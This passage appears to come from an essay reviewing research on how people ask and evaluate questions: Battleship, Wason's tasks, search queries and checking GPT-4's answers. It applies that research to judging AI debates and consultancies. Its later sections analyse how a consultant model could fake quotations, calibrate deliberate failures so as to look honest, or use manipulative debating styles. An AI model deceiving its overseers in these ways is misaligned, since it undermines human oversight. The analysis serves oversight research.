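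Pairs that asked more questions also aimed better, with a correlation of 0.684 between the number of questions and a targeting score that runs from 0 to 1. The questions may not have caused the better aim, since careful players may both ask more and shoot better. With eight answers, people had an average targeting score of 0.615, about the same as the 0.614 scored by a simple program that asked nothing and always fired at the tile most likely to hide a ship. People might have done much worse without the answers, but no group had to play without asking, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the answers helped.

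Grand and colleagues conclude that people are "remarkably good at asking useful questions", though they do not ask the most informative questions possible or use everything available to them. The averages support both conclusions, but "remarkably" seems generous for people who got two thirds of the available information from a question and then used it imperfectly.

### Why good questions are hard to invent

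Rothe and colleagues suggest that inventing a question is like searching through endless possibilities. People ranking six questions have to evaluate only those six, but people writing their own could ask almost anything and probably stop at the first question that seems good enough. This fits the results but doesn't explain which questions come to mind.

People sometimes come up with questions by reusing ones they have seen before. Liquin and Gureckis (2022), in *Where Questions Come From*, had some participants rank three kinds of Battleship question before inventing their own. One group's set included "How many ships are [number] tiles long?", and another group's included "How many ships are horizontal?". In the first group, 47% of the questions people later invented followed a pattern from their set, compared with 38% in the second. Each pattern was much rarer among people who had not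 seen it. Only 17% of the reused questions had the same wording and meaning as the original, so most people were adapting what they had seen.

Participants adapted the questions they reused fairly well, gaining 0.40 bits more than a random choice among the possible versions would have, but 0.34 bits less than the best version. Seeing examples did not make people's questions more informative overall, because a pattern that suited one board could be weak on another. The examples were no better than the questions people commonly ask anyway, so the experiment does not show whether excellent examples would help. A more serious weakness is that many participants paid little attention. Liquin and Gureckis discarded more than half of the responses and kept only 56 of 107 people, although the results were similar among the 30 who had asked a valid question every time.

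People may also avoid some informative questions because the answers are hard to use. Cheyette, Callaway and colleagues (2023), in *People seek easily interpretable information*, studied this with Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden code and learns from feedback how close each guess was. The standard code has four pegs in six possible colours. A first guess of four different colours gains 3.06 bits of information on average, while a guess of four reds gains only 1.50. But the feedback on four reds is just the number of reds in the code. The feedback on four colours might be that one peg is right and two more belong elsewhere, which leaves 132 possible codes for the player to work out. Cheyette and colleagues argue that an answer isn't very informative to a person who can't draw the right inference from it. In *Representational constraints shape human information-seeking*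 (2025), six further experiments with two strategy games supported a model in which people simplify what they learn and look for information they can handle in simplified form.

If this is right, some of the middling questions in Battleship may have been sensible choices. The length of a ship is easy to remember and combine with other facts, unlike the total number of tiles occupied by three ships. But this can't be the whole explanation. Few people thought of asking for the location of a ship's top left tile, though it is also easy to understand and people ranked such questions highly when they saw them.

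A related idea is that people keep only a few possibilities in mind, and so ask questions that separate those few. Cohen and Lake tested a version of this idea on their rankings from Twenty Questions. A simulated player that considered 20 randomly chosen objects out of 1,000 matched the human rankings nearly as well as one that considered them all, with a correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.78. With five objects, the correlation fell to 0.44. People therefore seem to consider more than a handful of possibilities when they evaluate questions, or to use a shortcut with the same effect, such as thinking in categories like animals and tools. Cohen and Lake did not analyse the ideal questions that their players typed, so we don't know whether people consider as many possibilities when they invent questions.

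People also ask questions whose answers they already know. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (Testoni, Bernardi and Ruggeri, 2023) analysed about 19,000 successful games of GuessWhat, in which two players look at the same photograph and one asks yes/no questions to find out which object in it the other has been assigned. An AI model estimated which objects each answer had ruled out. By this estimate, players asked an average of 1.13 more questions after only one candidate was left. In one game, where the target was a clock, the player asked whether it had "TRAIN" written above it. The answer was "no", which left only one possible clock, but the player still asked whether it had "STATION" written above it. The answer to these extra questions was "yes" 70% of the time, and Testoni and colleagues think that players were checking their conclusion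 before making their only guess.

Players also asked some uninformative questions much earlier. About a quarter of their questions ruled out no candidates even when several remained. In photographs with many objects, 9% of opening questions ruled out nothing. One example was "Is it an animal?" when every candidate was an animal. Testoni and colleagues suggest that such questions help players check that they have the same set of objects in mind. Some questions may also only appear uninformative because of errors by the AI model, which wrongly ruled out the actual target in about 14% of exchanges in a test. People doing the same task were hardly more accurate.

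Testoni and colleagues report that people gained less information per question than a random player if the count stopped once one candidate was left. The random player is a demanding baseline. It divides the remaining objects into two groups arbitrarily, with every division equally likely. For eight objects, most such divisions are close to even, so its first question gains about 0.9 bits out of a possible 1. Unlike the random player, a person has to find a property that divides the objects and put it into words.

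### How much of this applies to oversight

Questioning is easier in these games than in oversight, because players know from the rules what could be true. A judge in a consultancy must also think of the facts that would distinguish the two answers. In the "Muck Man" session, neither answer mentioned whether people wanted to become changelings, and someone who had not seen how this related to the answers might have passed over the question if it had been in a list.

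Some evidence suggests that people can recognise good questions without a list of possibilities. Cohen and Lake's players did this, but they already knew a lot about things like kitchens and tubas. Even so, the correlation between their average ranking of questions and information gain fell from 0.87 after four earlier answers to 0.62 after six, partly because of one game with an unusual object. Judges who know little about the subject may get worse at recognising good questions after fewer answers.

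The answerer's honesty matters even more, because it changes which questions are good. A judge who is undecided between two answers could ask a consultant, "Which answer is right?" If the consultant were honest and well informed, the reply would give the judge a full bit of information, enough to settle the matter. In a real consultancy the reply gives no information, because the consultant defends the assigned answer whether or not it is right. In Battleship, people's rankings of questions matched an ideal observer's, which shows that people can tell how informative an honest answer would be. None of these experiments tested whether people can recognise a question that a liar would find hard to answer.

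Some habits that look wasteful in a game may be useful when answers are unreliable. A confirmation question gains nothing if all the earlier answers were true. But if a player is only 90% sure of the last candidate because an earlier answer might have been wrong, and one answer in ten contains an independent error, asking "Is it this one?" gains about 0.21 bits. This works for accidental errors, but a consultant who has lied once will probably confirm the lie. The preference for answers that are easy to interpret may also suit a judge, who can check an exact quotation more easily than a long explanation of the plot.

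Vague questions get less accurate answers, even from an honest partner. In the game run by Grand and colleagues, Spotters answered 93% of simple questions correctly but only 82% of vague ones, such as "Is red close to green?". If errors are equally likely in both directions, this lowers the most information a yes/no question can provide from about 0.63 bits to 0.31. There were only 49 vague questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

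Vague wording can also make an honest answer look like a lie. One Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", was told "yes", and fired a long series of misses in that area. The Captain began the next question with "you lied". When the two swapped roles, the former Spotter used a question to reply that nobody had lied, since a ship at A2 *was* on or before c6. The Captain had good reason to believe this because both players had earned less as a result of the misunderstanding. A judge would not have good reason to believe the same explanation from a consultant.

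## Positive testing and the reading of answers

Unlike a Battleship player, who has no favourite among the possible boards, a judge usually leans towards one answer after the opening speeches. This can affect both what they ask next and how they interpret the reply. Psychologists used to call both effects confirmation bias and treat it as a basic fault in human reasoning. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of the evidence showed something less harmful: a preference for positive tests, which are questions that should get a "yes" if the hypothesis is correct. This preference concerns only which questions people ask, and whether it leaves them too confident depends on the problem and on how they interpret the answers.

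### A rule about three numbers

The best-known evidence came from an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that he had a rule in mind about sets of three numbers, and that 2-4-6 fitted it. They could propose as many other sets as they liked, and he told them whether each one fitted. Once they were highly confident, they announced what they thought the rule was. Few people were right on their first announcement, according to McKenzie's review chapter *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two. People with that answer in mind tried sets such as 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, which fitted both rules, so they got a "yes" every time.

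Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so these tests could never have produced a "no". Suppose someone thinks the two rules are equally likely. The set 8-10-12 gets a "yes" under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the information gain is zero. After ten such tests, the person should still give each rule a 50% chance. The set 2-4-7 would settle the question, because it fits only the broader rule. This is a negative test, since the person's own hypothesis predicts a "no".

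Positive tests can still rule out other possibilities. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", 1-3-5 would have got a "no". Klayman and Ha showed that the value of each kind of test depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true one. For someone whose guess is "goes up by two", the possibilities include these:

| True rule | The guess is | Positive test that exposes the error | Negative test that exposes the error |
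|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | none | 2-4-7 |
| Three even numbers | partly right | 1-3-5 | 4-6-2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1-3-5 | none |

Wason deliberately chose a rule of the first kind. In the third case, someone who used only negative tests would be just as badly misled. Klayman and Ha conclude that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases that should fail if one's hypothesis is right, which is what Wason's experiment measured, or testing cases that are likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which is what philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended.

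### When to expect a "yes"

People usually can't know how their guess relates to the truth, but they may know roughly how often the thing they are trying to predict occurs. Suppose an AI model has given 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a supervisor suspects that the wrong ones are the 100 that contain dates. The supervisor is partly right, since 60 of the answers with dates are wrong, but 40 of the 900 without dates are wrong too.

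If the supervisor checks an answer with a date, there is a 40% chance that it is correct, which would show that the suspicion is too simple. If the supervisor checks an answer without a date, the chance of finding an error is only 40 in 900, or 4.4%. The positive test is nine times as likely to reveal a fault in the hypothesis. In general, if the hypothesis predicts the property of interest in as many cases as actually have it, this ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the proportion of cases with the property. Positive tests therefore do better when fewer than half of cases have the property. Klayman and Ha think that most real problems meet both conditions, since people mostly try to explain unusual things, such as diseases, and don't take seriously a hypothesis that predicts far too many or too few of them. Wason's task doesn't meet the first condition, because sets that go up by two are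 a tiny fraction of sets that go up.

However, the two tests reveal different faults. Checking answers that contain dates shows the supervisor which ones they suspected wrongly. The errors they would miss are all in answers without dates, and those errors may matter far more. Klayman and Ha make this point about contagious diseases, where doctors need to look for missed cases among people the test has cleared. If the supervisor already has a list of known errors, they can find out about misses more easily by counting how many of those errors lack dates. In this example, 40 out of 100 do. Klayman and Ha also count this as a positive test, because it starts from cases known to have the property of interest, which here is being wrong.

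Another of Wason's tasks allows both kinds of positive test. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel also has an even number. The logical choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. McKenzie reports that typically under 10% of people choose this pair, and *Information Selection in Noisy Environments with Large Action Spaces* (Tsividis, Gershman and colleagues, 2014) gives 4% for Wason's 1968 version. Most people choose A and 2. In Klayman and Ha's terms, both are positive tests, because A should have an even number under the rule and 2 is already known to be one.

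Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is sensible if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger pack in which vowels and even numbers are both rare. Suppose that 10% of the cards in the pack have a vowel, 20% have an even number, and the person thinks it equally likely that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated. Turning over the A then has an expected information gain of 0.61 bits, compared with 0.15 for the 2, 0.05 for the 7 and 0.01 for the K, so the usual choices are the best two. If instead half the cards have a vowel and 80% have an even number, the expected gain is 0.31 bits for the 7 and only 0.01 for the 2. McKenzie reports a later finding by Oaksford and Chater that people turn over the equivalent of the 7 more often when the things named in the rule are common.

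Navarro and Perfors (2011) extended the defence of positive testing to cases where nobody can list all the possible rules. If most plausible rules are true of fewer than half the things they could apply to, a case picked at random will probably get a "no" whichever rule is correct. A case that fits the tester's own guess has a more even chance of either answer, so the answer will eliminate more of the possible rules.

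Both defences require the property in question to be rare. Oaksford and Chater's also fails if the rule is only about the four cards on the table, as Wason's participants could reasonably have assumed, because the card showing 2 then cannot break the rule. People do much better when the subject is familiar. If the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19, they correctly check the beer drinkers and the people under 19. They may also do better when someone else supplies the hypothesis. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses they were given to assess, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses. This is mildly encouraging for debate, where the judge is given both answers.

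### Interviewing to test a hunch

In debate and consultancy, the judge has two rival answers and needs a question whose reply will depend on which is right. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in interviews. Snyder and Swann (1978) asked one group to find out whether someone was an extrovert, and another whether someone was an introvert. Both groups chose questions from a list, and they tended to pick ones that people normally ask someone already known to have the trait they were testing for. For instance, people testing for extroversion often chose to ask how the person would liven up a dull party.

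This question is poor because introverts can answer it as easily as extroverts. Both accept its premise and describe something lively, so the interviewer gets what looks like evidence of extroversion from either. Klayman and Ha argue that the mistake was choosing an undiagnostic question, not using a positive test. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, in this case of introversion, but introverts and extroverts will usually answer it differently.

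Trope and Bassok replied to Snyder and Swann in 1982 with an experiment that showed people how common each possible answer was under each hypothesis, and people then chose the more diagnostic questions. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes this reply and a more elaborate test by Skov and Sherman (1986). Skov and Sherman asked participants to imagine visiting a planet with two kinds of invisible creature, such as Gloms and Fizos. To find out whether a creature was, say, a Glom, participants wrote two yes/no questions about features chosen from a set of 12. They could see what percentage of each kind had each feature. Because the setting was imaginary, nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

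The table shows some features from a later version of this task. The credences and information gains are for someone who starts at 50%.

| Question | Gloms who would say "yes" | Fizos who would say "yes" | Credence in Glom after "yes" | Credence in Glom after "no" | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you gurgle a lot? | 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.147 |
| Do you wear hula hoops? | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.147 |
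| Do you exhale fire? | 50% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.147 |
| Do you eat iron ore? | 28% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.001 |

Skov and Sherman found that people strongly preferred the more diagnostic questions. They almost always chose a highly diagnostic question that could count against their hypothesis over a weak one that could support it. Among equally diagnostic questions, people had two further preferences. They preferred positive tests, so someone testing whether a creature is a Glom would rather ask about gurgling than about hula hoops, although one question is just the other with "yes" and "no" swapped. They also preferred questions whose answer would be nearly certain if their hypothesis were true, so they would rather ask about gurgling than about exhaling fire, even though both are positive tests.

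Neither preference reduces the expected gain here, because it is the same for all three questions. In McKenzie's view, a biased choice of questions may waste effort but cannot by itself make anyone overconfident. Someone who asks only about gurgling will be right about the creature as often as they expect to be, if they move their credence to 0.64 after a "yes" and 0.17 after a "no".

### What an answer proves

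People don't adjust their credence by the right amount when they get an answer. Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, studied how people choose questions separately from how they use the answers. People testing the Glom hypothesis with a question like the one about hula hoops reported a credence of 0.62 after the answer that favoured it, close to the correct 0.64. After the answer that counted against it, they reported 0.27 instead of the correct 0.17. They treated the two answers as more equal in strength than they were.

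This error favours the hypothesis under test, though it looks small. Suppose someone asks a series of independent questions of this kind and misreads every answer to the same degree. Their log odds will move towards the truth 93% as fast as they should if the creature is a Glom, but only 49% as fast if it is a Fizo. They will eventually give up a false hypothesis, after about twice as many questions as necessary. A judge who has reason to keep the debate short may stop well before then.

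The preference for nearly certain answers is part of the problem. If a Glom will almost certainly gurgle, a "yes" is weak evidence for the Glom hypothesis and a "no" is strong evidence against it, so treating the two answers as similarly strong favors the hypothesis. With the question about exhaling fire, a "yes" is the stronger evidence, so the same mistake would work against the hypothesis.

McKenzie describes two other ways in which positive testing can combine with misreading to produce overconfidence. First, people notice the presence of a feature more than its absence, so a positive test makes a bigger impression when the expected feature turns up, which is the answer that supports the hypothesis. Second, people tend to say "yes" when they answer questions in conversation. Suppose one in five of those who should answer "no" say "yes" instead, and the questioner doesn't allow for this.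 A questioner who starts with 50% credence in the Glom hypothesis should stay there on average, but will end up at an average of 53% after asking about gurgling and 43% after asking about hula hoops. The two questions are equally informative when creatures answer correctly, but the tendency to say "yes" shifts the questioner towards the hypothesis supported by the feature they ask about.

Some apparent misreading may be reasonable. McKenzie points out that if somebody told you the Earth was cone-shaped, you would doubt the source before you changed your mind about the Earth's shape. A judge with good reason to be 90% sure of an answer should likewise be suspicious of a single quotation against it. But for most real disputes, nobody knows how suspicious the judge should be.

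### Ignoring the rival hypothesis

People often consider how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis but not under the alternative. Michael Doherty and colleagues demonstrated this in 1979 with a problem about archaeological finds, and called it pseudodiagnosticity. Kern and Doherty tested for it again in 1982 with 65 medical students who had finished their academic training. The students had to decide whether a patient with a fever and a rash had disease A or disease B, which were equally common. They learned that 84% of people with disease A get the rash. They could then uncover one of three other figures: how common the rash was with B, how common fever was with A, or how common fever was with B.

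Knowing that 84% of people with disease A get a rash is useful only if you also know what percentage of people with disease B get it. If 20% of them do, the rash raises the probability of A from 50% to 81%. If 95% do, it lowers the probability to 47%. But people in these experiments tend to ask for another figure about disease A. Each of the 65 students did two such problems, and only 11 chose the right figure both times. If all had chosen at random, about seven would have.

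People may assume that the two percentages for the rash must add up to 100, in which case they would already know the missing one. Doherty and colleagues tested this explanation with 155 students by making it very clear that the figures could add up to anything. The students did somewhat better than usual, but the effect persisted. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* also showed that changing the relevance of the first feature people learned about affected whether they made the diagnostic choice.

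Doherty and colleagues think similar people can look competent in Skov and Sherman's experiment and incompetent in Kern and Doherty's because the problem is laid out differently. People choose well when they see the figures for both hypotheses side by side, but they usually don't realise for themselves that they need the figure for the rival hypothesis. In an earlier experiment by Chadwick and Doherty, which used Gloms and Fizos in both versions, this difference in layout was enough to produce both results. Tsividis and colleagues found similar competence in a game where players looked for a hidden number on a number line, using scanners that differed in range and reliability. In one experiment, the 26 players made a choice in the top 10% for expected information gain more than half the time. They had been able to practise with each scanner and see how often it was wrong.

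Trope and Mackie (1987) found that people made up diagnostic questions when the experimenters specified an alternative hypothesis, but not when they left it out. A debate judge has an advantage that many of these participants lacked, because the debate states the rival answer. But the judge isn't given percentages for how likely each piece of evidence would be under each answer. To weigh a debater's quotation, the judge has to think to ask how easily the other answer could account for it.

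### Searching the web and asking chatbots

Outside the laboratory, people's beliefs influence the queries they type. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the impact of nuclear energy, and wrote a search query on each. An assistant who did not know the study's purpose rated which way each query leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of queries leaned one way, and they tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In a second study, with 713 people who chose a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had been trying to confirm a belief.

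A one-sided query affects what people believe afterwards. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and their opinions then differed in the direction of the phrase. The same happened when 774 people read ChatGPT's replies to such queries instead of search results. On petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, people given opposite queries ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies explicitly acknowledged the opposing view.

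In a study of 130 people, those who made a second search of their own held on to their original beliefs at least as much as those who made only one. But prompting people beforehand to imagine the opposite query roughly halved the difference between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. To test changing the answers instead, Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots, one that gave the most relevant answer to a query and one that gave a balanced answer of the same length. The 793 users ended up with different beliefs about ageing and mental ability depending on which chatbot they had used, but rated the two as equally useful.

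These studies can't show that broader queries made people more accurate, because they measure how far beliefs move and most of the topics have no agreed right answer. The choice of query also explains only part of why beliefs persist. In one study, people's earlier beliefs about caffeine predicted their later ones nearly as strongly when everyone had to use the same query about both benefits and risks (0.55) as when they used their own queries (0.64).

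### Checking an AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave their probabilities again. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final probability. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 of what to look into.

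People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. After roughly 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than someone who agreed with the model every time. On average, participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

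Their explanations show that many took a failure to find any contradiction as support for the model's answer. One person who had become surer of a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another had checked each suggested point and found that their research agreed with the model. The model's suggestions were often undiagnostic. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

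It can be rational to become more confident after finding no contradiction. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction 30% of the time if the answer is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. A person who finds no contradiction should move to 80%, which will happen with 70% of wrong answers, but a person who finds one should drop to 33%. Over all the wrong answers, an ideal observer's log odds would fall on average, because the drops are much larger than the rises. If the research were useless, they would not change. Recchia and colleagues found that the average log odds for wrong answers rose, so their participants were not reading the evidence as an ideal observer would.

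Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may instead have been too cautious when they first saw the model's answer, and deferred to it only after failing to settle the question themselves. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", since AI was right more often than not. Everyone saw the model's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without it. Either explanation is a problem for oversight, because in both cases the research made people more confident in the model's wrong answers.

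Questioning the model directly did not work much better. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who questioned GPT-3.5 freely were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who first read an AI-written argument for each answer scored 73%, not reliably different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people took an average of 4.5 turns when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra turns may not have caused the errors. But the pattern suggests that some of the success came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the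 rest. As models improve, people will less often know better than the model, and this strategy will become deference to it.

### Asking the favoured side for more

A judge in a debate can make all these mistakes with one natural question. Suppose the judge is 60% sure that debater A is right and asks A, "Can you give me more evidence for that?" This is a positive test, since a debater who is right should be able to give more evidence. But a skilled debater who is wrong usually can too. If A produces something persuasive with probability 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong, the question's expected information gain is about 0.014 bits, well below the 0.05 penalty that Michael and colleagues applied for each round.

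If the judge asks A three times and gets three persuasive replies, their credence in A's answer should rise from 60% to 68%, assuming the replies are independent. But if the judge considers only how well the evidence fits A's answer, and vaguely assumes that a debater who was wrong would find a persuasive reply half the time, the same three replies will raise their credence to 90%. Each reply also makes A look better supported, which encourages the judge to ask A again.

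The judge can still ask positive questions. "Can you quote a passage in which the grandfather buys the asteroid?" is both positive and diagnostic. The judge could also ask the other debater to explain A's best quotation. The "Cosmic Yo-Yo" judge asked the less favoured side both questions. That side had two chances to recover, and its failure was better evidence than a third quotation from the winning side would have been.

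An opponent may protect judges from some of their own bias by raising the alternative. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2% for judges who started with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges who had initially misjudged the claims.

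Judges can misread arguments even when an opponent is there to challenge them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged an AI debate about a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length, which moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The study kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so those in typical debates may be less effective. Replacing the human judge with a language model may not solve the problem, because language models also show confirmation bias, as Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Failing to Falsify*.

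In a consultancy, the judge can ask only the consultant about the rival answer. When the "Muck Man" judge asked what an opponent would say, the consultant played down the correct answer. A judge who took this reply as the best case for the other side would have underestimated that case.

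## Questions put to someone with reason to mislead

In the asteroid example, asking for a quotation produces a convincing passage with probability 0.8 if the consultant's answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Those figures allow for lucky finds, but not for the possibility that a consultant who wants to win and finds nothing suitable might stitch together a few words about property and inheritance from an unrelated scene.

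Suppose a consultant with the wrong answer can fake a convincing passage in a share *f* of the cases where it has no real one. Its chance of producing a convincing passage then rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8*f*. The table shows how much the question helps a judge who starts at 50% and knows about the faking.

| Share of gaps the liar can fake | Convincing passage if right | Convincing passage if wrong | Likelihood ratio of a convincing passage | Expected gain (bits) |
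|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.28 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.03 |
| Three quarters | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The question is worthless if consultants with a wrong answer fake a passage three quarters of the time. Faking more often would work against them. If they always produced a passage, only consultants with a right answer would ever fail to produce one, and a well-informed judge would treat failure as proof of honesty. A liar who could always fake a passage would therefore do best to fail on purpose one time in five.

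A judge who doesn't know about the faking would be better off not asking. If the judge still moves to 80% after a convincing passage and 20% after a failure, their average log score falls from −1 to −1.32 bits, when they expected it to rise by 0.28.

A question's value depends on how easily a liar can imitate an honest reply. Quotations that software checks against the story are harder to fake than paraphrases. A specific claim is risky for a liar if later evidence could contradict it, and a liar has to invent any detail they did not prepare.

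### A test that no liar can reliably pass

Computer scientists have found questions that a liar provably cannot answer well. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a famous one in the 1980s. It is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by moving its points around without breaking any lines. In the example, an expert claims that two large graphs are *not* isomorphic, and a questioner who can't tell wants to check.

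The questioner secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its points, shows the expert the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough expert can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the expert can only guess. An expert who falsely claims the graphs are different therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/1024.

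A single round gives an undecided questioner 0.31 bits, barely more than the quotation question does. But the liar's 50% chance of answering correctly follows from the mathematics, so the questioner doesn't have to guess how skilled the liar is. Each round also uses a new coin flip, so the rounds are independent. After ten correct answers, a questioner who started at 50% should be 99.9% sure.

A human judge in a consultancy lacks most of what makes this test work. The questioner in the test knows the correct reply to every question because their own coin flip decided it, while a judge asking about a story they haven't read has nothing to check the reply against. The coin flip is also secret, whereas the wording of a judge's question often shows which reply would help the consultant. The test also only suits claims that, if true, let the person making them do something they otherwise couldn't.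 Someone who says that two wines taste different can prove it by telling them apart in a blind tasting, but there is no obvious equivalent for the claim that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats.

### Better questions for human liars

Without such guarantees, people are poor at spotting lies. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) cites a review of 206 studies in which more than 20,000 judges were right 54% of the time on average. In most lie-detection research, the judges only watched or read what someone else had recorded. Communication researcher Timothy Levine has argued that such studies miss how people detect lies in practice, which is by asking for information.

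*Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six experiments on how much an interviewer's questions affect judges' accuracy at detecting lies. In studies of this kind, people get a chance to cheat at a quiz for money, an interviewer asks them about it, and judges decide who is lying. In the first three experiments, questions the researchers had designed to be diagnostic raised accuracy above 70% for both students and experienced judges. The last experiment compared three sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%.

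Reversing the verdicts of the judges who were right 32% of the time would have given the correct answer 68% of the time, so the interviews contained useful information, but the judges drew the opposite conclusion from it. Federal investigators made this mistake in the fourth and fifth experiments, but students did not. A question can therefore separate liars from honest people and still mislead a judge who is wrong about how liars behave.

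Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) report in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* that one expert judged all 33 interviews correctly, and that 136 students who watched the tapes were right 79.1% of the time. But this was a proof-of-concept study with a single expert, and it is unclear how far such results would apply to AI models. An interviewer can sometimes settle the matter by getting a person to confess. An AI model trained to win arguments has no reason to confess, so questions meant to draw a confession may be useless against it.

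*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a review, criticizes research on what liars say more broadly. Judges in an experiment hear many similar statements and gradually learn what is normal for that set, but outside the laboratory there is usually one statement and nothing to compare it with. The review finds only sparse support for any of the methods it covers and concludes that none is close to ready for practical use. The lack of comparison statements is less of a problem for AI oversight than for police work, because a supervisor can collect thousands of a model's answers to similar questions.

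### Details that nobody prepared

One way to make lying harder, which police interviewers use, is to hold back evidence until the suspect has committed to a story. Another is to ask something the liar hasn't rehearsed. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some had, and others had only agreed to say so. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with predictable questions, such as what they did there. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where they sat in relation to the front door and how long the food took, and asked them to draw the restaurant's layout.

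Pairs of liars gave less consistent answers to the unexpected questions than honest pairs did. Liars had to guess what their partner would invent, because they had no shared memory of the room to draw on as honest pairs did. Vrij and colleagues could use these mismatches to classify up to 80% of people correctly, and the drawings worked best.

Unexpected questions can also expose a liar acting alone. *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) compared 43 people who told the truth about an upcoming trip with 43 who lied. The liars gave less detail than the truth-tellers about planning and transport, which they hadn't expected to discuss, but at least as much about the purpose of the trip, which they had expected to discuss.

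It is harder to show that the person asking notices these differences. Parkhouse and Ormerod had 60 students carry boxes between two buildings on a university campus, while 60 others got the same instructions and a map but only five minutes to invent a story. Ten trained interviewers asked each interviewee five general questions about the task, then five more that were either general, about planning, or about space and time.

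| Type of later questions | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

None of the overall figures was reliably better than guessing. But the result for questions about space and time came close, and each figure for truth-tellers or liars rests on only 20 interviews, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. If the percentages are accurate, an interviewer's verdict carries about 0.003 bits of information after general questions and about 0.07 bits after questions about space and time. That would be a large improvement, but 0.07 bits is still much less than the quotation question provides when nobody is faking.

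Parkhouse and Ormerod found that unexpected questions made interviews harder for both liars and honest people. This counts against the usual explanation for the technique, which is that honest people should find such questions no harder because they can answer from memory. People who read the transcripts afterwards judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, so the interviewers may have been too busy to use what they heard. By contrast, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket*, found that children's willingness to answer unexpected questions was a sign of whether they were lying, but that this did not help adults who watched the children to judge more accurately.

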